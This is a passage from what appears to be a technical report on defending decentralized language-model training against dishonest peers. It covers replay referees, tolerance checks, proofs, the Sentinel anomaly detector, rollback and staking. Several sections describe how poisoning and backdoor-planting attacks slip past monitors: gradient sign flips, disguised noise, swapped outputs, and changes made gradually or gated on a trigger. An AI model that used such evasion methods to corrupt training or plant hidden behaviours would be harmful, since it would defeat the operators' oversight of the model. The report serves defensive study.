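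Say two machines train for 8,000 steps and end with different hashes. The referee finds the false result as follows:

1. Both machines send the hashes they saved every 400 steps. They agree at step 2,000 and disagree at step 2,400.
2. Both rerun those 400 steps and save a hash every 20. They agree at step 2,140 and disagree at step 2,160.
3. Both rerun those 20 steps with a hash at every step, and first disagree after step 2,151.
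4. Both list the hashes of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
5. If the inputs match and the outputs don't, the referee recomputes that one operation. If the two disagree about the inputs or about which operation to run, the referee checks the model's description and the earlier hashes.

The machines rerun 420 steps, about 5% of the job. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes. Saving 20 snapshots of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights takes a few hundred gigabytes, and a single hash of its weights and optimizer state took about 15 seconds.

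All of this depends on RepOps, a library from Gensyn that performs additions in a fixed order on every card. Arun and colleagues found that training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer on a 40-gigabyte A100, a data-centre card, and 374% longer on a 16-gigabyte T4. The paper's introduction gives the overhead for large matrix multiplications as below 30%, but its benchmarks show 60–70% on an RTX 3090, a card closer to what a volunteer might own.

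Checking fewer steps does not reduce this overhead, because the peer has to use RepOps for all its work if a verifier may recheck any of it. On the A100, auditing 1% of steps would raise total compute to about 1.7 times that of ordinary training, with nearly all of the increase due to RepOps.

The 2025 version of RepOps worked on one GPU at a time, in 32-bit precision. By September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues had used RepOps to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for about a month. They fixed the order of the training text and of the averaging between machines, so anyone can replay any step exactly on a single supported device, such as an Apple computer.

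They estimate that their system is about five times slower than optimized training, not counting the hash of the model's state, which took about six seconds at every step. With hashing on, as in the actual run, it was 6.7 times slower, processing 169,000 tokens per second compared with 1,136,000 for ordinary software on the same machines. The team plans to move the hashing onto the graphics cards, which should remove most of those six seconds. They also used 8-bit arithmetic to save time, and the loss ended about 0.2 higher than in a comparison run at 16-bit precision.

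Gensyn ran all the machines in this experiment and used data parallelism. In a pipeline over the internet, peers would also have to process passages and average weights in a recorded order, even as machines join and leave.

### Accepting small differences

If the check tolerates small differences in results, peers can use their normal, fast software. The tolerance must be wide enough to accept results from honest machines but too narrow to allow a useful attack. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of setting it for single operations in trained models. One calculates the largest error that rounding could cause. The other measures the differences between four types of GPU and multiplies them by a safety factor of three.

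The measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. The researchers then searched for changes that would stay within the tolerance and make Qwen3-8B, a language model, choose a different next token. With a strict worst-case tolerance, they succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts, depending on the target token. A tolerance based on probable rounding errors reduced this to 2.4%, and they never succeeded with the measured tolerances.

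Su and colleagues applied the measured approach to training, using ten types of card. Their verifier replays an interval, then computes weight gradients twice on the same batch, once with its own final weights and once with the weights the company saved. It compares gradients instead of weights because a small learning rate can make a false update hard to see in the weights. A middle stage has no loss from which to compute these gradients, but a verifier could use the activation gradients in the peer's log.

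The researchers tested this on four models. The verifier caught every case of skipped data, outdated gradients, undeclared low precision and altered input. In a harder test, the attacker knew the verifier's tolerance and added as much of a harmful gradient as the tolerance allowed. This attack changed 86% of the chosen predictions of Qwen3-4B without the check and none with it. The older method of measuring the distance between weights let all the attacks on this model succeed when snapshots were 2,000 steps apart.

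Small errors within the tolerance could add up if they always push in the same direction. In the harder test, the attack raised the score of the token it was promoting by about 0.000003 over 100 steps, compared with 0.6 without a check. If the increase continued at that rate over the 60,000 steps of Pluralis-8B, it would reach only 0.002. A different attack or a wider tolerance could change this result.

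A pipeline would probably need a wider tolerance. Both studies used 32-bit arithmetic for their honest runs, whereas IOTA sends activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds about 65,000 times more coarsely. If the verifier uses another replica's weights instead of the peer's own snapshot, the tolerance also has to cover the differences between the two sets of weights.

Honest machines can also fail a check. Before Su and colleagues added their safety factor of three, up to 0.43% of honest steps exceeded the tolerance. At that rate, an honest peer would have a 35% chance of failing at least one of 100 checks. With the safety factor, they saw no false alarms in most tests but rejected 1.1% of intervals after switching training datasets.

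Rechecking 5% of the work with a committee of five verifiers added 14.3% to the total computation when snapshots were 2,000 steps apart, and rechecking 1% added 3.1%. These figures are for training only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights with a simple optimizer that stores no extra state. A full pipeline stage would have much larger snapshots, and at Pluralis-8B's pace, just reaching the end of a 2,000-step interval would take 32 hours. For volunteers with mixed hardware, a measured tolerance still looks more practical than RepOps because it adds little overhead to the steps that nobody rechecks.

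### Proving each step instead of rerunning it

A peer could also attach a cryptographic proof that it did the computation correctly. Anyone can check such a proof quickly without seeing the weights, which would help in a network that has to keep them private. However, producing the proof takes a lot of compute.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 survey by Xia, Xu and Wang, puts the time to prove one fine-tuning step at 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, on an 80-gigabyte A100. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and that a laptop can check the proof in 7.6 milliseconds. The tests use different hardware and settings, so the proving times are not directly comparable.

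Both results are for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The prover has to commit cryptographically to the fixed weights only once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds in Xia and colleagues' system. In pretraining, all the weights change at every step. If commitment time is proportional to the number of weights, committing to the billion weights of a middle stage in Pluralis-8B would take 40 to 50 seconds per step, almost as long as the step itself, and the proof would take additional time.

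If proving a step takes 1,000 times its normal computation, asking for proofs of only 1% of steps would still make training take about eleven times as much computation.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. Their system instead proves the loss of a finished model on text that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a proof could reveal a ruined model, but it would not identify the stage peer responsible, and it would miss a hidden behaviour that barely changes the loss.

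## Monitoring activations for anomalies

A verifier can record the usual pattern of a stage's messages and flag any peer whose messages stray too far from it. This takes less computation than reruns or proofs, and the verifier doesn't need the model's weights or have to repeat any of the work. Unlike reruns and proofs, however, it can't establish whether a peer's numbers are correct, only whether they look normal.

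Sentinel, from Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research, is the most thoroughly tested detector of this kind for pipeline training. It caught nearly all crude tampering with activations, usually within a few steps, but almost none of the sign changes in activation gradients. The evidence contradicts the claim that the attacks it misses are harmless.

### How Sentinel decides what is normal

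Sentinel's verifiers run on SWARM's trainer nodes, which already handle every activation and activation gradient. Only honest peers take part in the first 1,000 steps, a warm-up during which the verifiers collect statistics and flag nobody. In practice, an operator would start the run on its own machines and admit volunteers later.

For each stage, the verifier keeps a moving average of the activations:

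mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) h̄ₜ

Here h̄ₜ is the mean of the activations that unflagged replicas sent at step t, and β is 0.9. The newest step therefore makes up 10% of the average, and steps more than about 22 back together make up less than 10%. A second average, with β = 0.8, is of the activation gradients. Averaging over many passages cancels most of what is specific to each and leaves the pattern they share.

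An honest activation doesn't match this average, because it belongs to one particular passage. It should, however, lie at a typical distance from it. Sentinel measures the distance in four ways:

- the normalised L2 distance, which is the length of the difference between the two lists of numbers, adjusted for their size
- the absolute deviation, which adds up the differences without squaring them, so a few large ones count for less
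- the sign-flip ratio, which is the share of numbers whose sign differs from the average's
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of numbers onto random lines, sorts the results and measures how far apart the sorted lists are.

The verifier then compares each distance, Γ, with those from the past 100 steps. It finds their median, q₂, and their quartiles, q₁ and q₃, which enclose the middle half of the values. It flags the peer if

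|Γ − q₂| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁)

for any of the four measures. The gap between the quartiles is called the interquartile range, and a few extreme values barely affect it.

Suppose the distances for one stage have a median of 0.42 and quartiles of 0.40 and 0.46, so the interquartile range is 0.06. With k = 1.5, the starting value for activations, the verifier accepts distances between 0.33 and 0.51. A peer at 0.48 passes, but peers at 0.60 and 0.05 fail. The lower bound prevents a lazy peer from passing by sending a copy of the average.

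If too many of the recorded distances fall outside the range, the verifier multiplies k by 1.1 and checks again, up to ten times. One increase would widen the range to 0.32–0.52. If far fewer than the operator's target fall outside, the verifier reduces k in the same way. In the main experiments, the range for activations also had to extend at least 15% of the median in each direction, so that trivial differences in a very steady stage wouldn't trigger alarms.

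A peer is removed after five violations, or immediately if its distance is extreme. Verifiers also share which passages a flagged peer has handled, so that they don't flag the next peer for an error it received.

Monitoring adds little to the cost of training. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the price of a trainer node at about $0.15 an hour, so 32 trainers would add about 3% to the cost of 128 rented workers, and SWARM needs trainers even without monitoring.

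### What it catches

Precision, recall and F1 measure a detector's performance. Precision is the share of flagged peers that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious peers that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

In the main tests, all attackers in a run used the same type of tampering. On C4, the web text also used for the undefended losses given earlier, Sentinel's recall was 100% for eleven of twelve versions of activation tampering and 92% for the other, which added noise. Precision was 100% for nine of the twelve and at least 85% for the rest. The final losses were between 3.81 and 3.84, compared with 3.82 without an attack. With zeroed activations, the loss was 3.81, compared with 11.76 without Sentinel. Sentinel removed most attackers after six or seven steps, and it requires five violations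 before removing a peer.

Sentinel also caught every peer that added noise to honest activation gradients or replaced them with constants, plain random numbers or old values. Snewin's example of a cheat that would save a worker computation is sending random gradients, so catching them matters for networks that pay for work. Statistically disguised noise was harder to catch. On C4, Sentinel flagged only 75–79% of the peers that sent it in place of activation gradients, after an average of 100 to 230 steps, and the loss ended between 3.94 and 3.97.

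In harder tests, three of the eight peers in each middle stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. The table shows these results and those of a longer run in which half the peers in each middle stage were malicious but only one attacked at a time.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, C4 | 84% | 92% | 88% | 3.83 | 3.82 |
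| 0.6B model, FineWeb | 82% | 92% | 87% | 3.83 | 3.84 |
| 0.6B model, OpenWebText | 92% | 87% | 90% | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| 0.6B model, C4, 30,000 steps | 76% | 86% | 81% | 3.36 | 3.35 |
| Llama 4 design, 0.4B | 74% | 92% | 82% | 3.62 | 3.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 1B | 95% | 97% | 96% | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3 design, 4B | 95% | 69% | 80% | 3.71 | 3.67 |
| 0.6B model in SWARM, 128 workers | 100% | 67% | 80% | not stated | not stated |

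The precision on C4 implies that Sentinel flagged about seven of the 65 honest peers in the middle stages. It flagged no peers in runs without attackers, so these false alarms seem to be side effects of the attacks. This is reassuring for an operator who expects few attackers, because with a fixed rate of false alarms, most flagged peers would be honest.

In the 4B model, nearly a third of the attackers escaped detection, and the final perplexity was about 5% higher than in the clean run. Dolatabadi and colleagues regard this as close to the baseline. The two runs used a small batch and lasted only 5,000 steps, so they don't show whether the difference would grow.

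The SWARM test is the most realistic. Each of the 32 trainers kept its own moving averages, and the trainers shared only their counts of violations after the warm-up. No honest peer was flagged even though the trainers worked from slightly different averages. A third of the attackers went undetected, but the training loss didn't diverge.

During Pluralis-8B, Pluralis's public dashboard listed all the trainers as company machines, and at one point it showed volunteers providing only 8% of the computing power. That run would have suited Sentinel well, since Sentinel needs honest verifiers. The newer version of Agora has no trainers, so the verifiers would need another trusted place to run.

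### Why the moving average matters

To test the moving average, Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced it with the plain average of the current step. Against delayed activations, precision fell from 100% to 23%, and the final loss rose from 3.83 to 6.25. Recall stayed at 100%, but only because the detector flagged almost everyone. Flagging all 104 peers in the middle stages, 24 of them attackers, would give the same 23% precision. In an average over eight replicas, each attacker's false message has a weight of one eighth, while a moving average dilutes it further with earlier honest messages. How far back the moving average reaches matters less, since β = 0.6 and β = 0.99 both gave a precision of at least 90%.

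The four distance measures also work better together than alone. Under mixed attacks on C4, the final loss was 10.27 with only the normalised L2 distance, 6.33 with only the sliced Wasserstein distance, and 3.88 with only the absolute deviation. However, the absolute deviation alone flagged more honest peers than the full set did.

Starting the detector early caused false alarms, because activations change quickly at the beginning of training and the thresholds had not settled. Precision stabilised after roughly 1,000 steps.

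A moving average can be slow to adjust to a sudden change. Snewin reports that Pluralis Research's developers dropped an early method of limiting large gradients because its moving average took a long time to readjust after a sudden jump in the gradients, which slowed learning. A similar jump in an honest run could leave Sentinel comparing peers with an outdated average. Sentinel's rule of ignoring alarms that affect more than half of a stage is meant to prevent this, but colluding peers can exploit that rule.

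### What it misses

Sentinel caught no peer that flipped the signs of activation gradients on C4 or FineWeb, whether the peer flipped all the signs or a random 1%, 10% or 30% of them. On OpenWebText, it caught about four of the 24 peers that flipped 1% of the signs, but also flagged about 29 honest peers. The final loss was 3.99, slightly worse than the 3.96 without Sentinel.

A likely reason is that the average activation gradient is close to zero. If a number in an honest activation is usually about 5, reversing its sign moves it about 10 away from the average, which is easy to notice. But if a number in an activation gradient is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, its average is 0, and reversing its sign leaves it as far from the average as before. This explanation is incomplete, because old activation gradients should also look typical, yet Sentinel caught all the peers that sent them.

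Sentinel failed differently on the 1.2B model. When attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, its recall was 100% and its precision was 37.5%. Attackers made up 37.5% of the 40 middle-stage peers, so Sentinel must have flagged every peer, including the 25 honest ones.

On the same model, Sentinel detected none of the peers that added noise to activations or activation gradients. In the test with 256 peers, it detected 26% of those that added noise to activations. When the network compressed its messages, as Agora does, Sentinel missed all the peers that added random noise to activations.

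Dolatabadi and colleagues say that they did little tuning for the larger setups and that better settings might help. The need for tuning is itself a problem. They calibrated the thresholds in preliminary runs, and the target false-alarm rate for activations ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 100 depending on the setup. The settings for the 0.6B model did carry over to the Llama 4 and DeepSeek designs. An operator training a much larger model would have to hope that settings carry over again, since a full rehearsal with attackers would be expensive.

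### Are undetected attacks harmless?

Attacks weak enough to escape detection can still do substantial damage, according to the results of Dolatabadi and colleagues, although they argue that such attacks have little effect on training. Flipping 1% of the signs in the activation gradients raised the final loss on C4 from 3.82 in the clean run to 3.99. This increase of 0.17 makes perplexity about 19% higher. It is far too large to be chance, since repeating two other tests with five random seeds changed the loss by less than 0.01 in a typical run. By the rough estimate used earlier for undefended runs, the attack wasted nearly half of the training.

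Some other misses can fairly be called "harmless." Noise in the activations of the 1.2B model raised its loss only from 3.72 to 3.74. Noise in the activation gradients raised it to 3.81, increasing perplexity by about 9%. An operator who only wants to keep training from collapsing might accept that increase, but one who is paying for the computation probably wouldn't.

The argument also rests on a convergence theorem, which has three steps. The first limits the size of an undetected error:

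ε ≤ τ / (L_Ω (1 + γ)).

Here τ is the detection threshold, γ is the malicious share of the stage, and L_Ω is the most that the distance measure can change for a given change in its input. With τ = 0.3, L_Ω = 2 and γ = 0.25, the limit is 0.12. The second step multiplies this by γ and by the sensitivities of the dishonest peer's stage and the later ones, which gives the largest possible change in the averaged weight gradient, ζ. The third step shows that over T training steps

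average squared gradient ≤ (ℒ₀ − ℒ*) / (αT) + (Cζ² + Dσ²) / α.

The first term depends on the gap between the starting loss, ℒ₀, and the lowest possible loss, ℒ*, and shrinks as training continues. The second term remains, and contains the ordinary noise from random batches, σ², and the attackers' contribution, ζ². The other letters are constants. Because ζ is proportional to the threshold τ, halving τ halves the largest lasting gradient error the attackers can cause.

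The theorem assumes that fewer than half the peers in each stage are malicious, the loss is smooth, the errors are small, and no peer cheats during averaging across replicas. It also assumes a fixed threshold and a simpler optimizer, whereas the experiments use adaptive thresholds and AdamW.

A more serious problem is that the first step doesn't prove what the other two need. L_Ω is an upper limit on how much the measure changes in response to an error, so an error below ε is certain to pass, but an error above ε may pass too. For example, suppose the average is zero and an attacker reverses the activation gradient (3, 4) to (−3, −4). The change has a length of 10, but both gradients are at a distance of 5 from the average, so the measure stays the same. The theorem therefore limits the harm from errors smaller than ε, but not from larger errors that go undetected. Closing the gap would require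 a measure that always changes in response to a large error, which is hard to achieve with four numbers that summarise an activation with millions of entries.

### Attackers who know the detector

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how Sentinel works. The attacker keeps a moving average like the verifier's, takes a version that is 22 steps old (11 for activation gradients), shifts it towards a fixed target and adds a little noise. Without a defence, this attack raised the loss to 7.78. Sentinel caught every attacker without flagging any honest peer, and the loss stayed at 3.84 or below.

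The result is only limited reassurance, because this attacker imitates the average activation, which honest activations don't resemble. A more capable attacker would compute the honest activation, apply the four distance measures to it, and search for the most damaging change that keeps all four within their usual ranges. Su and colleagues tested their replay check against similar attackers, who made changes as large as the check would tolerate, but no comparable test of Sentinel has appeared.

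A peer might also evade detection more simply, by processing two passages correctly and swapping the outputs. Both activations would be genuine and recent, so their size and spread should look normal, but the next stage would continue with the wrong text. A peer trying to save compute could process one passage and send the result for several. Sentinel usually caught activations from 100 steps earlier, perhaps because the weights had changed since then, but outputs swapped within the same step would come from the same weights.

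### Why a planted behaviour could pass

A verifier that detects disruption by checking for unusual messages can miss a peer that plants a hidden behaviour, because the peer may send unusual messages only when the trigger word appears. If the training text doesn't contain the trigger, the verifier never receives the activations that would reveal the change.

An attacker can also make the change gradually. Ersoy and colleagues added a tenth of the change every 25 steps, completing it after 250 of the 750 steps. Sentinel's moving average and its 100-step window would both have had time to adapt. With its usual settings, Sentinel would not have been switched on, because the whole fine-tuning run was shorter than its warm-up. An operator could shorten the warm-up for fine-tuning, where activations probably change less than at the start of pretraining.

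Sentinel might detect an altered replica, since in a stage with eight replicas the altered one would differ slightly from the other seven even on ordinary text. Nobody has tested whether this difference is larger than the normal variation between passages. Ersoy and colleagues ran no detector, and Dolatabadi and colleagues planted no behaviours. Until someone combines the two experiments, neither Sentinel's results nor Gensyn's warning about learned detectors settles the question. As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent test of Sentinel or published reply to it.

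### Detectors that use losses or weights

CLASP, the method planned for IOTA, looks at the losses instead of the messages. Quinque and colleagues compute the average loss of all the samples that passed through each miner:

average loss of miner i = (sum of the losses of its samples) / (number of its samples).

A miner is a suspect if the samples routed through it have an unusually high average loss. The evidence so far is a toy simulation with five layers of five miners and no neural network. Losses had a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and any route through a malicious miner raised both figures by 10%. The malicious miners had clearly higher average losses. Honest miners in the same layers had lower losses than average because their samples had avoided the attacker in that layer.

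The assumed attack is easy to detect because it raises the loss by 10%, or 0.45, which is more than twice the standard deviation of a single loss. If an attacker raised the loss by only 1%, it would take about 180 samples for the difference to reach three standard errors. CLASP also requires honest loss reports and no cooperation between layers. To guard against false reports, Quinque and colleagues suggest that last-layer miners submit their highest-scoring predictions, from which validators can recompute the loss.

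CLASP could catch some attacks that Sentinel might miss. For example, swapping activations between passages would raise the losses of those passages, even if the activations looked normal. But neither method is likely to catch a peer that reverses activation gradients, because the loss for the passage has already been computed by then.

Researchers have built more detectors for split learning, in which clients usually hold the first layers of a network and a server holds the rest. *SecureSplit* (2026) transforms the clients' activations to separate poisoned ones from honest ones, takes their coordinate-wise median, and keeps the activations near it. This relies on attackers poisoning only a small fraction of the activations. A stage peer that alters every message breaks this assumption for its own traffic, though the verifier could still compare that traffic with that of other replicas.

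*SplitOut* (2023) offers some evidence that outlier detection can reveal a backdoor. It detected a backdoor attack in at least 99% of runs on small image datasets, usually within the first 2% of batches. But on the hardest dataset, false alarms occurred in up to 41% of honest runs, depending on how much data the detector had. The attacker was also a server that interfered with its clients' training, not a peer that altered its own weights.

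Inspecting weights may work better against that kind of attack. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes detectors that track the direction of weight updates, because backdoors can push the weights in abnormal directions. The finance experiment added the same change ten times, which might leave such a trace. *ZORRO* (2025) searches for backdoors in the frequency pattern of weight updates and does not assume that most participants are honest. Each client runs the detector on its own update and attaches a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, which keeps the weights private. Such a proof would be far more demanding for a pipeline stage with a billion weights, and no published work has tested either approach on one.

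## What to do when a peer is flagged

A flag can be a false alarm, and even when there is a real fault, the flagged machine may not be the source. The operator therefore has to find out which machine is at fault before removing any permanently. Meanwhile, other passages are still moving through the pipeline, and false numbers may already have changed the weights.

### Finding the machine at fault

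In the duplication scheme of Lu and colleagues, the trusted central server narrows the suspects behind an alarm from three to two, the machine that raised it and the one in the previous stage. They assume that the first and last stages are honest, so the culprit is clear at the ends of the pipeline. In a six-stage pipeline, an alarm from stage 6 means that stage 5 cheated, and an alarm from stage 2 is false. In the middle, the operator needs more evidence, which repeated alarms provide if stages have replicas and routes are random. If a dishonest machine in stage 4 works with eight replicas of stage 5, it will be involved in all of the first eight alarms, and each replica in about one.

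A referee like the one in Verde could resolve the dispute after a single alarm, provided that honest machines produce identical results. Because the two machines disagree about one forward pass, the referee can skip the search through training steps and go straight to the first operation where their hashes differ. Arun and colleagues note that even the largest operation in a typical language model can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. If both machines are dishonest and give different answers, the referee exposes only one and accepts the other's false result.

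Sentinel's verifiers are trusted, so the system doesn't have to handle deliberately false accusations. When a verifier flags a peer in stage 3, for example, it tells the verifiers of later stages which passage is affected, to protect the honest peers there. Those verifiers mark any anomaly in that passage as "tainted by upstream", don't count it as a violation and leave it out of their moving averages. If the flagged peer sent a false activation gradient, the verifiers of earlier stages do this instead.

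This works only if a verifier detects the error at the stage where it starts. If the error goes undetected at stage 3 and crosses the threshold at stage 5, the peer in stage 5 gets the violation. Tainting also lets a dishonest peer in a later stage alter an already tainted passage without penalty.

### Keeping training going

The simplest response is to restart the step. This adds about 1% to the work if an attacker tampers with 1% of attempts, but if the attacker stays in the pipeline and tampers with 70%, each clean step takes 3.3 attempts on average.

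Lu and colleagues skip the suspected stages instead. If stages 3 and 4 of six are suspected, the central server sends stage 2's output directly to stage 5. The model can tolerate this because each layer adds a correction to its input, so stage 5 still receives an activation of roughly the usual form. But a third of the model is missing for that step, and half of it, stages 2 to 4, isn't updated. Stage 2 must stay unchanged because stage 3 holds the copy of stage 2's layers and can't update it while the server is skipping stage 3.

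In fine-tuning runs with GPT-2 and OPT-350M, training loss was lower with skipping than with restarting at most iterations. One would expect this when an attacker strikes often and is never removed, because skipping keeps part of the work from every attacked step. If attacks were rare, the two methods would give nearly equal losses. The models were also already pretrained, so the result may not hold during pretraining, when each layer's function is still forming.

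Sentinel keeps every peer working. It lets the false activation continue to the last stage, then replaces the activation gradients with their stored moving average during the backward pass, so the attacker sees nothing unusual. However, a peer's weight gradient depends on both the activation it received and the activation gradient, and the substitution corrects only the activation gradient. Hiding the detection also takes a lot of computation, since about 94% of the work on a passage remains if a verifier flags it at stage 3 of 16.

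When Dolatabadi and colleagues moved Sentinel to SWARM, they found that substituting zeros made training more stable than substituting the moving average. With zeros, the tainted passage contributes nothing to the affected stages' weight gradients. In a fixed grid, the whole affected pipeline would stop learning, but SWARM's random routing gives the affected peers other passages to learn from.

If a stage has replicas, sending the passage to another replica looks better than any of these options. Decentralized pipelines already do this when a machine misses its deadline (*Go With The Flow*, 2025). Only one stage has to repeat its work, and the second output helps test the flag. If it looks as odd as the first, the passage is probably unusual and the flagged peer innocent. However, if two of eight replicas are dishonest, a randomly chosen replacement for a dishonest peer has a one in seven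 chance of also being dishonest. No published test appears to combine rerouting with Sentinel.

### How far to roll back

If a peer tampered with training for some time before anyone noticed, the operator may want to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state. In data centres, *PHOENIX* (2026) saves a checkpoint at every iteration and restores training about 40 seconds after a machine fails. The latest checkpoint is usually good after a crash, but after tampering it may contain the damage, so the operator needs an older one. *SCOUT* (2026) describes recovery as restarting from the latest checkpoint "known to be complete and clean", and points out that faster checkpointing leaves diagnosis as the bottleneck.

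The operator has to restore a checkpoint saved before the first false message, not just before the flag. The table shows how much training the operator would then have to repeat. It assumes a checkpoint every 100 steps, so the repeated training is the detection delay plus an average of 50 steps. The times assume the 58-second steps of Pluralis-8B, although the Sentinel detection delays come from a much smaller model.

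| How the operator catches the peer | Average delay (steps) | Steps to repeat | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, zeroed activations | 6.5 | 57 | 55 minutes |
| Sentinel, 30% of activation signs flipped | 71 | 121 | 1.9 hours |
| Rechecking 1% of steps, with tampering at every step | 100 | 150 | 2.4 hours |
| Sentinel, disguised noise in activation gradients | 230 | 280 | 4.5 hours |
| Sentinel, 1% of activation-gradient signs flipped | 1,516 | 1,566 | 25 hours |

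The last row covers only the few such attackers that Sentinel caught, all on OpenWebText. The typical detection delay is a poor guide to how far back to go. In a 30,000-step run on C4, the median delay was 5 steps but the average was 264, because a few attackers went undetected for much longer. If the peer kept logs, a verifier can replay them to find the first false step, but one clean interval doesn't prove that earlier ones are clean.

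For crude attacks that Sentinel catches quickly, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint would waste more training than it saves. The run with zeroed activations was never rolled back, and it ended at the same loss as a clean run. Rolling back is easier to justify when the attack is discovered late, or when a peer has planted a behaviour that further training may not remove. The operator should suspend the suspect before rolling back, since otherwise it can repeat the attack during the replay.

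False activations corrupt the weight gradients of every stage, so all stages have to roll back to the same step. If a peer changed only its own weights, restoring that one stage might be enough, but this is untested.

### Who keeps the clean copies

Pluralis Research ran machines in every stage of Pluralis-8B, so it could have saved checkpoints without relying on volunteers. A full checkpoint takes about 103 gigabytes. Keeping one for every 100 steps of the past day and one for each day of the 40-day run would take under 6 terabytes. In IOTA, miners upload their full weights and optimizer states at each full synchronization, and the orchestrator could archive these uploads.

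Volunteers can also store the copies if the operator records a hash of each when it is made. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the copy since, but not that it was clean when it was made. Storing it on the operator's own machines doesn't show that either, because the weights on those machines include whatever the volunteers contributed to the averages.

### Rebuilding a stage from its neighbours

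Sometimes no copy of a stage is left. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, describe CheckFree, which fills the gap with a weighted average of the stages on either side:

new weights of stage s = (a × weights of stage s−1 + b × weights of stage s+1) / (a + b).

Here a and b are the squared sizes of the two neighbours' latest weight gradients, so the neighbour that is still changing more gets more influence. If a is 4 and b is 1, the new stage is 80% stage s−1 and 20% stage s+1. The new stage is a crude replacement, but neighbouring layers do partly similar work, and training adapts it to its place. Recovery takes about 30 seconds.

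Blagoev and colleagues simulated failures while training a model with 500 million parameters. When each stage had a 5% chance of failing per hour, CheckFree reached the target loss in 368 hours, compared with 558 for checkpoints every 100 steps and 420 for Bamboo-style redundant computation. At 16%, CheckFree took 563 hours, while redundant computation still took 420. A variant called CheckFree+ can also rebuild the first and last stages, because it regularly swaps them with their neighbours during training so that each is trained in both positions. It took 355 hours at 5% and 461 at 16%.

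CheckFree assumes that stages fail by crashing and that their neighbours are honest. A dishonest neighbour can supply false weights and exaggerate the size of its gradient. If both neighbours' true gradient sizes are 1 and one reports 99, the new stage becomes 99% a copy of that neighbour's weights. An operator could limit this by fixing both shares at one half and comparing the weights from several replicas of each neighbour, though equal shares slowed learning in the researchers' tests. CheckFree also fails if two adjacent stages are lost at the same time.

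Copying a surviving replica's weights to a new peer is risky when peers may be dishonest, because the survivor may be the attacker. Blagoev and colleagues call recovery trivial whenever at least one replica survives, but that holds only if the survivor is honest. No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to rebuild a stage without checkpoints while allowing for dishonest neighbours. CheckFree might still help if a peer has planted a behaviour in one stage and no clean copy exists, because discarding and rebuilding that stage could remove the behaviour. Nobody has tested this.

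### Five strikes

Removing a peer at its first flag would soon empty the network. If a detector wrongly flagged each of 128 honest peers with a probability of 1% per step, it would remove 1.28 peers per step on average at first, and half of them would be gone after 69 steps.

Sentinel's limit of five violations makes honest peers less likely to be banned. Sentinel also removes one violation from a peer's count after 100 consecutive clean steps, and it bans a peer immediately only if a deviation is more than 100 times the threshold.

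How well the counter protects honest peers depends on the false alarm rate and on whether the alarms are independent. With independent alarms at a rate of 1%, and one violation forgiven per 100 clean steps, an honest peer would last about 880 steps on average. A run of several thousand steps would therefore still lose nearly all its honest peers. At a rate of 0.1%, the average rises to about ten million steps. Sentinel's false alarm rate must have been far below 1%, since it removed no peers in runs without attackers.

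The counter barely helps if false alarms repeat. A peer whose card rounds in an unusual way might trigger one at every step and be removed after five. Many peers can also trigger alarms at once, for example when the training text changes. Sentinel ignores alarms that affect more than half of a stage, but in the published pseudocode this rule clears only the tainted marks and leaves the violations on the peers' records. An implementation should also cancel those violations.

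The forgiveness rule lets an attacker stay in the network while committing four violations at the start and about one more for every 100 clean steps, or roughly 600 over a run as long as Pluralis-8B. This is a small problem, because Sentinel neutralises much of the effect of each flagged violation and the peer has to work honestly 99% of the time.

An immediate ban is riskier for honest peers than a temporary suspension. When attackers sent all ones as activation gradients, Sentinel removed every attacker after a single step, but it also removed about three honest peers. A suspension would stop the attack just as fast and leave time to check whether the flagged peers are malicious.

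In SWARM, the trainers keep their shared count of violations in the distributed hash table, which participants' machines maintain. The trainers should therefore sign their entries. Otherwise a dishonest peer could erase its own violations or invent some for others.

### Removal and return

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that removing peers doesn't have to slow training, because an open network has plenty of others to replace them. This is plausible for a popular run, but not when a detector flags whole stages, as Sentinel did in the 1.2-billion-parameter test. An operator should limit how many peers the system can remove from a stage at once, and keep a trusted machine in each stage.

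A peer that the operator clears has to copy the stage's current weights again, because training went on without it. The trainer could then put it on probation, giving it passages that another replica also processes and using only the other replica's results until the two agree consistently. This would take some extra computation but would not put the model at risk.

SWARM's original ban ends as soon as the peer announces itself again. This is reasonable for a peer that crashed, but it lets a cheating peer straight back in. Even a permanent ban blocks only one identity, so if new identities are free, a banned attacker can return within minutes. Removal therefore has to make the attacker lose something, such as a deposit.

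## Deterring cheating with pay, stakes and reputation

A network that only bans cheaters lets them keep whatever they gained before the ban. The network can also require each peer to put down a deposit, called a stake, and take it away if the peer is caught cheating, which is called slashing. A verifier can then make cheating unprofitable while checking only a small share of the work, because a peer risks its whole stake with every false message.

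### How large a stake has to be

Suppose cheating saves a peer c per unit of work, and the verifier catches each false unit with probability q. A peer that cheats on every unit lasts 1/q units on average before it loses its stake, S, and by then it has saved c/q. Cheating therefore loses money only if

S > c/q.

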